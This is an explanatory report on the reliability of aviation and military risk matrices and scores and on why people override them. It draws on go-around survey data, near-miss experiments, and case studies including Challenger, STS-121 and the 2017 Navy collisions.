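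That paper describes an attempt to learn the relationships from data instead. It used 655 reports of accidents and minor incidents involving twin-engine jets and turboprops, coded for 29 factors such as weather and crew experience, to train a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to separate severe outcomes from mild ones. On reports it hadn't seen, the best model correctly classified about 70% of the severe cases and 66% of the mild ones on average.

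This is better than chance, but it doesn't show that a network would beat a FRAT. The researchers did not score the same flights with a FRAT because they found no widely accepted tool to compare against. Every flight in the data had also gone wrong, so the network had no uneventful flights to learn from. The severe cases came mainly from accident investigations, and the mild ones mainly from shorter incident reports that often left out details about the airport or crew. The researchers coded some missing details as "absent", so the network may partly have learned to recognise the type of report.

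The same number of points can also mean different things at different companies. Jeff Whitman, president of the Air Safety Group, told AIN, an aviation news outlet, that a hazard worth 4 points at a company with young pilots might be worth only 2.5 elsewhere. A company that copies another's form is therefore using points set for different pilots. A total of 20 could be risky for one crew and acceptable for another, so Whitman advised against relying on the total alone for a go/no-go decision.

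Military scores can have equally obscure weights. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, Wall (2011) examined a U.S. Army matrix that weights likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6, and found no explanation for either number. (Wall describes the weighted values as multiplied together, but the scores printed in the matrix are sums.) An event that is "highly likely" and "catastrophic" scores 4.0, just above one that is "almost certain" and "serious", at 3.8. Swapping the weights would give the second event the higher score.

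Wall's more basic objection is to the estimates themselves. He cites research in which people treated probabilities below about 5% as zero. Dangerous operations depend on probabilities in that range. Even a "frequent" event on the Army's scale has a probability of only about 0.2% per exposure. If Wall is right, a crew choosing between "occasional" and "seldom" is making a distinction that people generally make badly.

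### How people read a matrix

A manager who approves a job often reads a risk matrix that someone else has filled in. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people read these matrices in two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. The team was based mainly at the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, which studied risk communication.

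In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw the likelihood and impact of made-up flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger as the risk increased, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two risks a council had reduced more. People averaged 7.60 correct answers with the standard matrix and 7.21 with the text, a difference too small to rule out chance. Those who saw the matrix with growing cells averaged 7.75, and their advantage over the text group was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for people's skill with numbers.

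People had difficulty partly because each step on the scale stood for a fivefold increase, while labels from 1 to 5 made the steps look equal. In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, the researchers gave some participants the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead. The average score rose from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18. The improvement remained when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels. The choice between a matrix and text made much less difference, which suggests that the numbers on the axes matter more than the grid.

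The participants were not commanders or safety managers, and the floods were hypothetical. In the first experiment, the format made no detectable difference to the scores of participants who had used matrices before, but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion. The experiments do show that a matrix isn't self-explanatory, and that a simple change to its labels can help.

Colour may also bias which risks people choose to reduce. In *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet on later experiments, Sutherland and Protopopescu reported that people preferred to move a risk from one colour of cell to another. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. The work was still under review when they wrote the leaflet. In approvals, a planner who can add only one precaution may use it to bring an amber flight down to green, even when it would remove more danger from a red flight that would stay red.

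### The case for keeping the scores

Defenders of matrices accept many of these faults but think critics expect too much. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that a matrix is quick, keeps a group on topic, and supports a decision without making it. He adds that a hazard on the list of high risks needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth. Talbot is a risk consultant who helped build a commercial risk assessment platform that includes matrices, so he has an interest in their continued use, but his points are reasonable.

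In Talbot's example, a group assesses the risk that someone will slip on water from a leaking kitchen pipe. The group first calls the event unlikely, then checks the incident reports, finds more than seven cases in ten years, and raises the rating. Checking the records was the useful step, and the form gave the group a reason to do it. Talbot also notes that the final rating is still low but calling a plumber would cost very little, so nobody should use the rating alone to decide whether to fix the pipe.

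Thomas and colleagues concede that using a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that starts a discussion of the risks will help. But they think companies should replace matrices with formal decision analysis, which uses actual probabilities and losses. When oil industry staff defended matrices as good communication tools, Bratvold replied that using them meant "having the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*.

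The alternative to scoring is more practical for some decisions than for others. Wall's preferred method for earthquake damage uses geologists, engineers, insurance data and a computer simulation. A military program office can do that kind of work when deciding whether to accept a weak fuel tank for thirty years. A boat crew called out before dawn doesn't have time, so without a score it would realistically have an unstructured conversation or no discussion at all.

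For that crew, a rough sorting of hazards may be enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool that can help people decide which issues to treat first. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, acknowledges the weaknesses of traditional matrices and builds an improved version. Some of the improvements are simple, such as written definitions, axis labels that show the true size of each step, and an alarm for any single extreme factor. These would make the forms more accurate and easier to read but wouldn't supply good estimates of rare events.

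### What a poor score justifies

An unreliable score weakens the case for obeying it, but doesn't show that the person who overrides it knows better. Suppose a crew rates the chance of hitting a hillside as "seldom" and the commander thinks it should be "unlikely". The commander is estimating the same tiny probability, which is hard for anyone to judge, and may know less about the valley. Whether experienced people judge risk more accurately than scores do is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

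The general unreliability of matrices is also a bad reason to approve a particular flight, because it applies equally to every flight. A better reason is a specific fault that someone else can check. A coxswain who cancels a trip rated green can point to the one factor scored at 10. A plant manager who wants to proceed despite a red rating can show that the matrix rates every severe event as red, however improbable, and can produce failure data for the equipment. The known faults of additive scores better support overrides like the coxswain's, because a sum can easily hide a reason to stop.

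A decision-maker can override a score without thinking it is wrong. Wall argues that risk depends partly on how the decision-maker feels about the possible losses, and that a matrix fixes this judgement in advance through its colours. In his earthquake example, a manager who regards a total cost of 20 units as normal finds the risk significant, while one with the same forecast and otherwise identical preferences does not if the cost they regard as normal is above about 27.8. Similarly, a commander who accepts a high-risk rescue may agree with the crew about the danger but put more weight on the life at stake. Better estimates wouldn't settle that disagreement, so it matters more who has the authority to make the choice.

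An inaccurate score can still be worth following when it only requires a second opinion. If a flight rates high because of a badly designed matrix, the lieutenant colonel who reviews it may find little wrong and approve it within minutes. A crew that skips the review because it distrusts the matrix loses the chance that the colonel will notice a danger that the crew missed and that was not on the form.

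## When do people set a score or limit aside?

People override scores for several reasons besides doubting their accuracy. Researchers have studied these reasons mostly in airline cockpits, laboratories and courtrooms, where people are in a somewhat different position from a commander overriding a risk worksheet. There is little direct data on such commanders.

### Landing from an unstable approach

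The largest field measurement concerns a fixed limit rather than a score. An airliner should be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by the time it descends to a set height, often 1,000 feet above the ground. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and most airlines require the crew to go around (break off the landing and climb away). A crew that lands anyway has made a permissive override.

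According to Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews continue 95% to 97% of these to a landing. At the upper end of both ranges, an airline that flew 100,000 approaches a year would have 4,000 unstable ones, and its crews would go around on only 120.

These rates come from earlier studies that Blajev and Curtis cite. Organisations that track compliance also told them off the record that crews had long gone around on only 3% to 5% of unstable approaches, though a couple of airlines had compliance close to 100%. If those private accounts are accurate, crews can go around after almost every unstable approach.

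The count probably misses many smaller breaches. Most policies require a go-around when an aircraft is outside even one limit, but the tracking programmes that Blajev and Curtis heard about record an approach only when it is outside more than one.

The 97% figure shows that trained professionals can routinely disregard a written safety limit, but it is a poor estimate of how often commanders override a red worksheet. A landing crew has a minute or two to decide, and both landing and going around carry some danger. Flight crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. A commander often has hours to decide and can usually cancel without putting anyone at risk.

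### What the pilots remembered

The Foundation commissioned a survey from the Presage Group, a consultancy, to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) reports that 2,340 airline pilots answered it online in 2012. Two-thirds were captains, and the median pilot had 10,000 flight hours. Each recalled a recent unstable approach and answered questions about the minutes before the decision to land or go around.

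About half the pilots had done both within the past five years. Presage randomly assigned these pilots to recall either a landing or a go-around, so that differences between the answers would reflect the events more than the kind of pilot involved. Blajev and Curtis give the results for the two groups:

| What pilots reported | Went around | Continued | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
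| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| Gut feeling for threats (out of 6) | 4.30 | 3.29 | Yes |
| Knowledge of the aircraft's limits (out of 6) | 4.72 | 4.77 | No |
| Fatigue (out of 6) | 2.75 | 2.92 | No |
| Influence of peer pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Influence of company pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 | No |
| Weather clear enough to fly by sight | 73% | 85% | Yes |
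| Contaminated runway, for example with water or ice | 12% | 6% | Yes |

The pilots who continued knew the limits as well as those who went around, but they felt much less threatened. They also heard fewer warnings. Across the whole sample, 56% of pilots who went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. Many of those who landed regretted it later, even though they mostly described the landing as normal.

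Pilots gave all these answers after the event. A pilot who remembers going around has a reason to remember the danger as serious, and random assignment can't remove that bias. Presage correctly identified the kind of event from the psychological answers alone 85% of the time, but it might have done equally well if pilots had adjusted their memories to match what they did. The two groups were also unequal, at 16% and 36% of the sample. If more people gave up when Presage asked them to recall a go-around, the comparison is less fair than it looks.

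Smith and colleagues think good weather led crews to underestimate the risk. The crews who landed may also have been in less danger, since a dry runway in clear air is easier to land on. Presage did not sort the approaches by how dangerous they actually were, so the survey can't show whether this was the case.

### When the limit seems too strict

In a second experiment, Presage gave the pilots an imaginary flight and randomly varied the wind, the runway length and how well the brakes would grip. The pilots gave their own limits for how far off path or speed they could be before going around.

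The pilots' personal limits were often looser than the official ones. They thought an aircraft should be on its path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. They were much more cautious when braking was poor, so in effect they adjusted their limits to runway conditions, though their companies set a single limit for every runway.

Blajev and Curtis expect pilots to ignore a rule when they don't believe breaking it is unsafe. They also found the Foundation's guidance inconsistent. Under it, crews should be stable by 500 feet in clear weather, but an aircraft circling to land may keep turning until 300 feet. A pilot could reasonably conclude that 300 feet is safe for other approaches too.

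They propose letting crews relax some limits within bounds that the company sets. Suppose the rule is to touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before descending towards a long, dry runway, the crew could agree to allow ten seconds if there was enough spare distance. On a short, slippery runway the limit would stay at seven. Crews would then make the exception before they were under pressure, and everyone in the cockpit would know about it.

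The pilots were answering questions about an imaginary flight, so their answers are only indirect evidence about sign-offs. Still, commanders could lose respect for a worksheet in much the same way if it rated nearly every routine night flight as high risk.

### Commitment to a plan already under way

Pilots call the urge to finish what they have started "press-on-itis". A Flight Safety Foundation task force studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997. It identified press-on-itis in 42% of them, and crews started a go-around in only 17%.

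The analysts knew each of these flights had gone wrong, which makes it easier to see a decision to continue as a mistake. They also had no matching group of crews who pressed on and landed safely. We therefore can't tell from the 42% how much press-on-itis raises the risk of an accident.

Blajev and Curtis suggest that procedures can strengthen a crew's commitment to landing. At the height where the aircraft should be stable, the pilot flying often calls out something like "Landing". The crew can still go around until it deploys reverse thrust on the runway, but doing so now means taking back a decision the pilot has announced.

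A commander approves a mission before take-off, when stopping is easier. But in the National Guard's process, an officer accepts the job before the crew assesses its risk. The unit may have spent days preparing by the time the worksheet reaches the final approver. That could make the flight harder to refuse, although the landing data can't show whether it does.

### Getting away with it before

People also override limits because nothing went wrong the last time. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this with experiments on near misses, which are events where luck helped prevent a failure.

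In one study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and their ratings after a failure differed from both.

The next studies looked at what people choose after learning of a near miss. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed every participant the same failure data but gave only some a paragraph about earlier near misses. Across these studies, people told about near misses tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Putting an accurate probability on a form may therefore do little to stop this complacency.

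A run of successes is usually very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a manoeuvre ends in an accident once in 1,000 attempts. A pilot who tries it 50 times has about a 95% chance of never having an accident. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the chance would be about 99.5%. Fifty successes are therefore barely any evidence of which risk is the true one, but they may make the pilot very confident.

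Expertise doesn't seem to stop near misses from making people less cautious. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes later research by the same team, in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

However, people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios that included a storm approaching an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful.

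Smith and colleagues write in their Flight Safety Foundation article that crews who continue unstable approaches usually "get away with it", become convinced that they can manage the danger, and continue the next time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of departures from a standard the normalisation of deviance. A company may not notice this happening. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), a study of two decades of uncrewed NASA flights found that people were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety.

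The near-miss experiments resemble a go/no-go sign-off more closely than the landing data do, because participants had time to consider the odds and some of them worked for NASA. But the missions were imaginary, so a bad choice put no crew at risk.

### Distrust after seeing the tool make a mistake

People may also abandon a tool because they have seen it fail, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make imperfect forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. In 2018 the same researchers reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

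Those were low-stakes forecasting tasks, and participants could compare each forecast with the right answer. Commanders rarely get such clear feedback. If one in 100 flights rated red ended in an accident, red would be an extremely serious warning, but the other 99 flights would land safely, and the form would look wrong to their crews even though it was accurate.

### Never looking at the score

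Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania and found that distrust was a secondary reason for setting a risk score aside. The state introduced the score in 2020 to estimate whether a defendant will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison.

The score adds up points to a total between 0 and 18. For example, a defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. If the total is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the judge's sentencing form to suggest ordering a background report on the defendant. The judge doesn't see the score, because the state's sentencing commission removed it from the display after public criticism.

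Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision. The commission's figures also showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

The judges' most common explanation for not using the tool was that it was no use to them. They already had settled habits about when to order a report, and nearly half found that the reports contained little they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Some didn't know where on the form to look. One couldn't believe the county was using such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Many had doubts about reducing a person to a number, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but these objections tended to come up later in the conversation. Of four judges who strongly supported other risk tools, only one regularly consulted this one.

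Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, and she discloses that she has supported campaigns against such technology. However, she thinks judges interested in risk tools were more likely to agree to an interview. If so, the wider group of judges may use the tool even less than those she interviewed.

A judge could ignore this score without breaking any rule, whereas someone has to sign a military worksheet. Yet a crew can fill in the worksheet after deciding to fly, and a busy officer can sign it without reading it. Pruss's interviews suggest that any organisation where this happens could check whether the approver learns anything new from the score.

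### Information the form leaves out

Military guidance encourages commanders to use their own knowledge. In *Aircraft Commander*, written for crews in the U.S. Air Force's Air Mobility Command, which flies transport and refuelling aircraft, Bordenave writes that the pilot in command has "the best vantage point" for judging the mission, aircraft and crew together. For instance, the decision to fly with a faulty part may depend on the urgency of the cargo and the location of the next repair facility, and a standard form may not cover either.

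This is advice, not a finding about how commanders behave. Pruss cites evidence from public services on what people add when they depart from a score. In Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect narrowed a racial gap in their algorithm's recommendations by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the algorithm's weaknesses. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

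The staff in both places could have said they knew something the tool did not account for. A commander's note that reads "approved on local knowledge" has the same weakness, because it could refer to a recent weather report from the valley or just a wish to go. The note would be easier to check if the commander had to write down the specific fact.

### Blame for cancelling

A commander who cancels a mission has to explain why it didn't happen and can never prove that it would have ended badly, while one who goes ahead and is lucky may have nothing to explain. Dillon and Tinsley's first study supports the point about luck, since people rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. It did not test the point about cancelling, because none of the managers called the mission off.

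The pilots' survey gives only limited support. Of the pilots randomly assigned to recall a landing, 45% said their company reprimands crews for flying unstable approaches and only 4% said it does so for going around, so the formal penalties favour caution. Smith and colleagues found social pressure instead. Pilots who landed reported more pressure from crewmates and more worry about losing face, although the difference in peer pressure was small, as the earlier table shows.

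A commander could well be under more pressure than an airline pilot, because an airliner that goes around usually still delivers its passengers a few minutes late, while a cancelled mission may never take place. Bordenave describes completing the mission as the primary responsibility of the aircraft commander and crew. He also reminds them that not every mission is too important to fail, and that a training flight that can wait until tomorrow doesn't justify the same risk as an urgent mission.

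### Treating green as permission

Some people instead trust a good score too much. The FAA's *Flight Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)* warns pilots that a comfortable green score may tempt them to set off "with great enthusiasm". It tells them to look for the largest risks contributing to the total even then.

In 16 years of data that Blajev and Curtis describe, just over half of the aircraft that ran off a runway on landing had flown a fully stable approach and became unstable only during the landing.

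The limit still helps predict accidents. If about 4% of approaches are unstable and they lead to nearly half of these accidents, an unstable approach is roughly 20 times as likely to end off the runway as a stable one. But a crew that stops checking once the approach has met the limit could miss a later problem. Many airlines require a formal call at the height where the aircraft should be stable, but no further calls for a long stretch afterward, when the crew could still go around. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts and repeated calls that continue down to the runway.

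The accident data don't show whether these crews relaxed because they had passed the check. A military flight wrongly rated green may also get less scrutiny than one wrongly rated red, because a more junior officer can approve it.

### Scoring to stay below the threshold

A crew that wants to fly can also avoid needing an override by changing its answers on the risk worksheet. The FAA warns that personal biases may skew an assessment to suit the pilot's goals, and recommends writing the assessment down well before the pressure of departure. Bordenave reminds crews that the purpose of the worksheet is not to "get a certain score". Neither gives figures for how often crews change their answers.

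Pruss cites field studies of police officers and legal professionals who feared that new algorithms would monitor their work and limit their discretion. Some manipulated the data to make the system useless. A crew that lowers its score on a risk form, by contrast, wants a believable score that will get the flight approved.

Checking whether totals bunch just below a cut-off is one way to look for the practice. On the Coast Guard's original form, amber starts at 24, so many 22s and 23s with very few 24s and 25s would be suspicious. This wouldn't be proof, because crews that really change their plans, like the honest crew in the towing example, can produce the same pattern.

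To tell the difference, an investigator would need the first score, the final score and a record of what changed in between, such as the departure time or the crew list.

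## What happened when leaders went ahead despite a warning?

In six well-documented cases, people went ahead with a dangerous operation despite a warning. Only one case involved a risk matrix rating of unacceptable. A leader approved that flight anyway, and it returned safely. The other five involved engineers' advice, expired certificates, a pressure test, a weather limit and a risk form that went out of date.

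| Case | Warning | Type of warning | Who went ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle *Challenger*, 1986 | Engineers advised against launching below 53°F | Expert advice | Managers at the contractor and NASA | Seven deaths |
| Space shuttle flight STS-121, 2006 | Foam hazard rated "probable/catastrophic" | Risk matrix rating | NASA's Administrator | Safe return |
| U.S. Navy ships in Japan, 2017 | Expired training certifications | Certificates | Ship and fleet commanders | Two fatal collisions, 17 deaths |
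| *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig, 2010 | Pressure in a well that should have had none | Safety test | The rig's crew and the oil company's supervisors | Eleven deaths |
| Army helicopter in Florida, 2015 | Cloud and visibility worse than the briefed minimums | Fixed limit | The senior pilot | Eleven deaths |
| Charter helicopter at Calabasas, California, 2020 | Weather that was getting worse | Risk score, not updated | The pilot | Nine deaths |

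### Challenger: the night before the launch

The space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel booster rockets made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Since 1982, NASA had listed these seals as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle.

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers asked for a telephone conference with NASA that evening, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from the people on the call.

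The engineers argued that cold rubber would be stiffer and slower to seal the joint. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. He had inspected the boosters from the 53°F flight and found jet-black grease along almost a third of one joint, a sign that hot gas had got past the first of its two O-rings. Someone on the call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

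Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, argued that NASA had already accepted flying with only one dependable seal in each joint, and that the new data did not change this.

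Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. The most senior manager in the room then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. They reasoned that the data showed no clear link between temperature and damage, and that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut out pieces up to an eighth of an inch deep.

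Lund later testified that NASA normally made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly. That evening, his team instead tried to prove that the booster would fail, but could not. There was too little data from cold flights to prove either case, so the result depended on which side had the burden of proof.

The manager of Marshall's shuttle projects decided not to tell the more senior officials responsible for the launch about the dispute. *Challenger* took off the next morning at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

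### Rule-breaking, or following the rules?

The simplest explanation, which the Commission's findings encouraged, is that managers under pressure knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in July 1985, after an earlier flight damaged a backup O-ring. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, and the senior officials did not know about the constraint or the waivers. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

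Diane Vaughan, who coined "normalisation of deviance" while studying this accident, began her research because she shared this view and wanted an example of organisational misconduct. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she spent over a year on the case before picking the three most controversial apparent rule violations for closer study. She found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules.

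The waivers are her clearest example. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review before flight, and a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after that review. One Commission member was shocked to see "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but the phrase also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA had a written procedure for deciding which remaining risks it could accept. More than 700 other shuttle parts had the same criticality rating as the boosters, so the rating alone did not make the O-rings stand out.

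Vaughan also reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found a recurring pattern. Engineers found unexpected damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk. They then took the next successful flight as a reason to accept the same damage again, and over time they accepted more of it. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had written many of these assessments. Before that night, Boisjoly had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

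Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody broke the pattern. Managers and engineers had both come to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job, and information lost detail as it moved up through the organisation. At the lowest level of the readiness review, people might argue about a thick stack of charts for a whole day. By the time the issue reached the top, it was presented in two pages and ten minutes, without the doubts.

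For the years before the accident, her account is more convincing than the simpler one. It draws on over 122,000 pages of NASA records and on interview transcripts, and it explains why worried engineers kept signing waivers. If she is right, the waivers were sincere, and stricter enforcement of the rules would not have prevented them.

The managers' decisions on the final night are harder to excuse. They may have followed procedure, but they reversed their own engineers' advice without new test results and kept the dispute from the people who would make the final decision. Vaughan calls the launch a mistake rather than misconduct, but some people in the room had tried to prevent it.

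### STS-121: a red rating and a successful flight

NASA faced a similar choice 20 years later, after losing a second shuttle. In 2003, a 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. On the next mission, in 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off a different part of the tank.

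NASA removed the part that had shed foam in 2005. That left the "ice/frost ramps", pieces of foam that cover metal brackets on the tank to stop dangerous ice from forming. Engineers tried a new ramp design, but it did worse than the old one in a wind tunnel, so the next flight, STS-121, would use the old ramps.

*Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that before STS-121, NASA formally rated the shuttle's foam ramps "probable/catastrophic" on its risk matrix, which put them in the unacceptable category. STS-121 would be the first shuttle flight with a system rated this way. The heaviest piece of ramp foam known to have come off in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds, but computer models indicated that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and might destroy the shuttle if they hit the wrong place at the wrong time.

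At the readiness review in June 2006, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese both voted "no-go" on the shuttle launch. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that they crossed out the sentence on the official certificate saying they agreed to the launch. Each wrote by hand that he was no-go because NASA might lose the shuttle, but that he would not appeal the Administrator's decision.

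NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch. SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records his explanation at a press conference. He argued mainly that foam damage would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could inspect the damage and, if necessary, shelter on the International Space Station. The station could support them for about 82 days, and NASA expected to launch a rescue shuttle six or seven weeks after a call for help. Griffin therefore believed he was risking a vehicle and the shuttle program, but not the crew.

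He also argued that waiting could be more dangerous. NASA had to finish the space station before the shuttles retired in 2010, and a delay now might force it to rush six flights into the final year. Other managers added that a hasty redesign could make the foam problem worse, and that they needed flight data to understand it.

Griffin also disagreed with the rating. The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had caused neither of its two losses. He doubted that a disaster was "probable" over the 16 or so remaining flights. But Harwood explains that the engineers meant it was probable over about 100 flights. The two sides were using the same word for different periods, much as the oil companies' matrices defined "frequent" differently.

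If "probable" meant an even chance of disaster over 100 flights, the risk would be about 0.7% on each flight and about 11% over 17 more flights. The chance of flying 114 times without such a disaster would still be about 45%, so the shuttle's record was compatible with the rating that Griffin rejected. According to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006), engineers at Marshall also warned that the quality of the foam varied too much for past flights to set a limit on future losses.

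The shuttle program's manager, Wayne Hale, agreed with both the rating and the decision to launch. According to Spaceflight Now, he thought the foam was a clear danger over the life of the program, but that its risk on any one flight was in line with the shuttle's other risks. His position is more consistent than Griffin's because it doesn't depend on the matrix being wrong.

In this report's terms, the launch was an authorised risk acceptance. Hale said the risk was too high for him to accept alone, so he passed the decision up to the head of the agency. O'Connor said he had voted no-go to make sure the decision was made at that level.

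STS-121 lifted off on 4 July 2006, and its commander said afterwards that the crew had done everything it needed to do, according to CBS News' *Return to Flight*. Some foam beside a ramp came off, but a NASA fact sheet (2016) states that it weighed less than the quarter-pound limit for that area and came off more than 135 seconds into the flight. By then the air is too thin to slow loose foam much before the shuttle reaches it, so the impact is weaker.

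### Why the safe landing proves little

The safe return of STS-121 doesn't show that Griffin was right. Even if the risk was 0.7% per flight, the shuttle had a 99.3% chance of avoiding this kind of disaster. One success is therefore even weaker evidence than the pilot's 50 safe manoeuvres in the earlier example.

Nobody had to shelter on the station, so the landing also did not test the most important part of Griffin's reasoning. Harwood points out that the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps as the damaged one. O'Connor agreed that launching it would be a tough call, and said NASA would first have to feel very comfortable about sending another shuttle with the same design. Without that shuttle, the crew would have needed another way home, such as Russian Soyuz capsules. Griffin's claim that he was not risking the crew was therefore too strong, even though the dissenters accepted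 that the crew could return safely.

It is fairer to judge the decision by what he knew at the time. He had heard two days of open argument, knew exactly who disagreed and why, and had a plan for the crew if the foam did serious damage. *Challenger*'s senior officials had none of these advantages. His appeal to 114 earlier flights was the weakest part of his case, because managers had used similar reasoning about the O-rings.

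Spaceflight Now reported that NASA kept the ramps in the "probable/catastrophic" risk category even after they had performed well on one flight.

### The Navy's waivers in Japan

The U.S. Navy requires its warships to hold and renew certifications in 22 areas, including navigation and damage control. In 2017, many of the ships based in Japan were sailing with lapsed certifications under a form of waiver called a Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plan.

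The captain of a ship with a lapse had to apply for a waiver, and someone had to draw up a plan to reduce the risk. Federal News Network reported that the commander of the US Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, eventually had to approve each waiver. That commander also needed ships at sea. According to Military Times, the Navy always had to keep a set number of ships with missile defences on patrol because of the threat from North Korea.

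In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned about the strain on these crews. The Department of Defense replied that the Navy knew the risks and had accepted them because regional commanders wanted more ships in the area. Two years later, the GAO's John Pendleton told Congress he feared this had been "a bad gamble, in retrospect".

By then, two of the fleet's destroyers had collided with merchant ships. Stars and Stripes' *Navy enacts almost all changes recommended* reports that seven sailors died on the USS *Fitzgerald* in June 2017 and ten on the USS *John S. McCain* that August.

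Published figures for the lapsed certifications differ, mainly because they count different things:

| What the figure covers | 2015 | 2017 | *Fitzgerald* | *McCain* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfare certifications on cruisers and destroyers (GAO); ship counts from press reports on ten key mission areas | 7% expired | 37% expired | 10 of 10 expired | 6 of 10 expired |
| Certifications across the Japan-based fleet; ship counts out of all 22 required | 6% expired | 40% expired | 15 of 22 expired | 7 of 22 expired |

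The press counts in the first row come from the chairman's opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea* (2020), the record of a September 2017 hearing. The second row comes from a later Federal News Network report. The two sets of ship counts are compatible if the 22 include the ten mission areas. The *Fitzgerald* would then have had five other lapses and the *McCain* one.

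The GAO reported that 37% of the cruisers' and destroyers' certifications had expired, and almost every ship in the Japan-based fleet had at least one that had. Military Times misapplied the figure to ships, reporting that nearly 40% of the cruisers and destroyers lacked valid certifications.

Because lapses were so common, they can't by themselves explain why these two ships had collisions and others did not. The *Fitzgerald* was worse than average both in its warfare areas and in its certifications overall. The *McCain* had 60% of its warfare areas expired, well above average, but only 32% of all its certifications, below the fleet's 40%.

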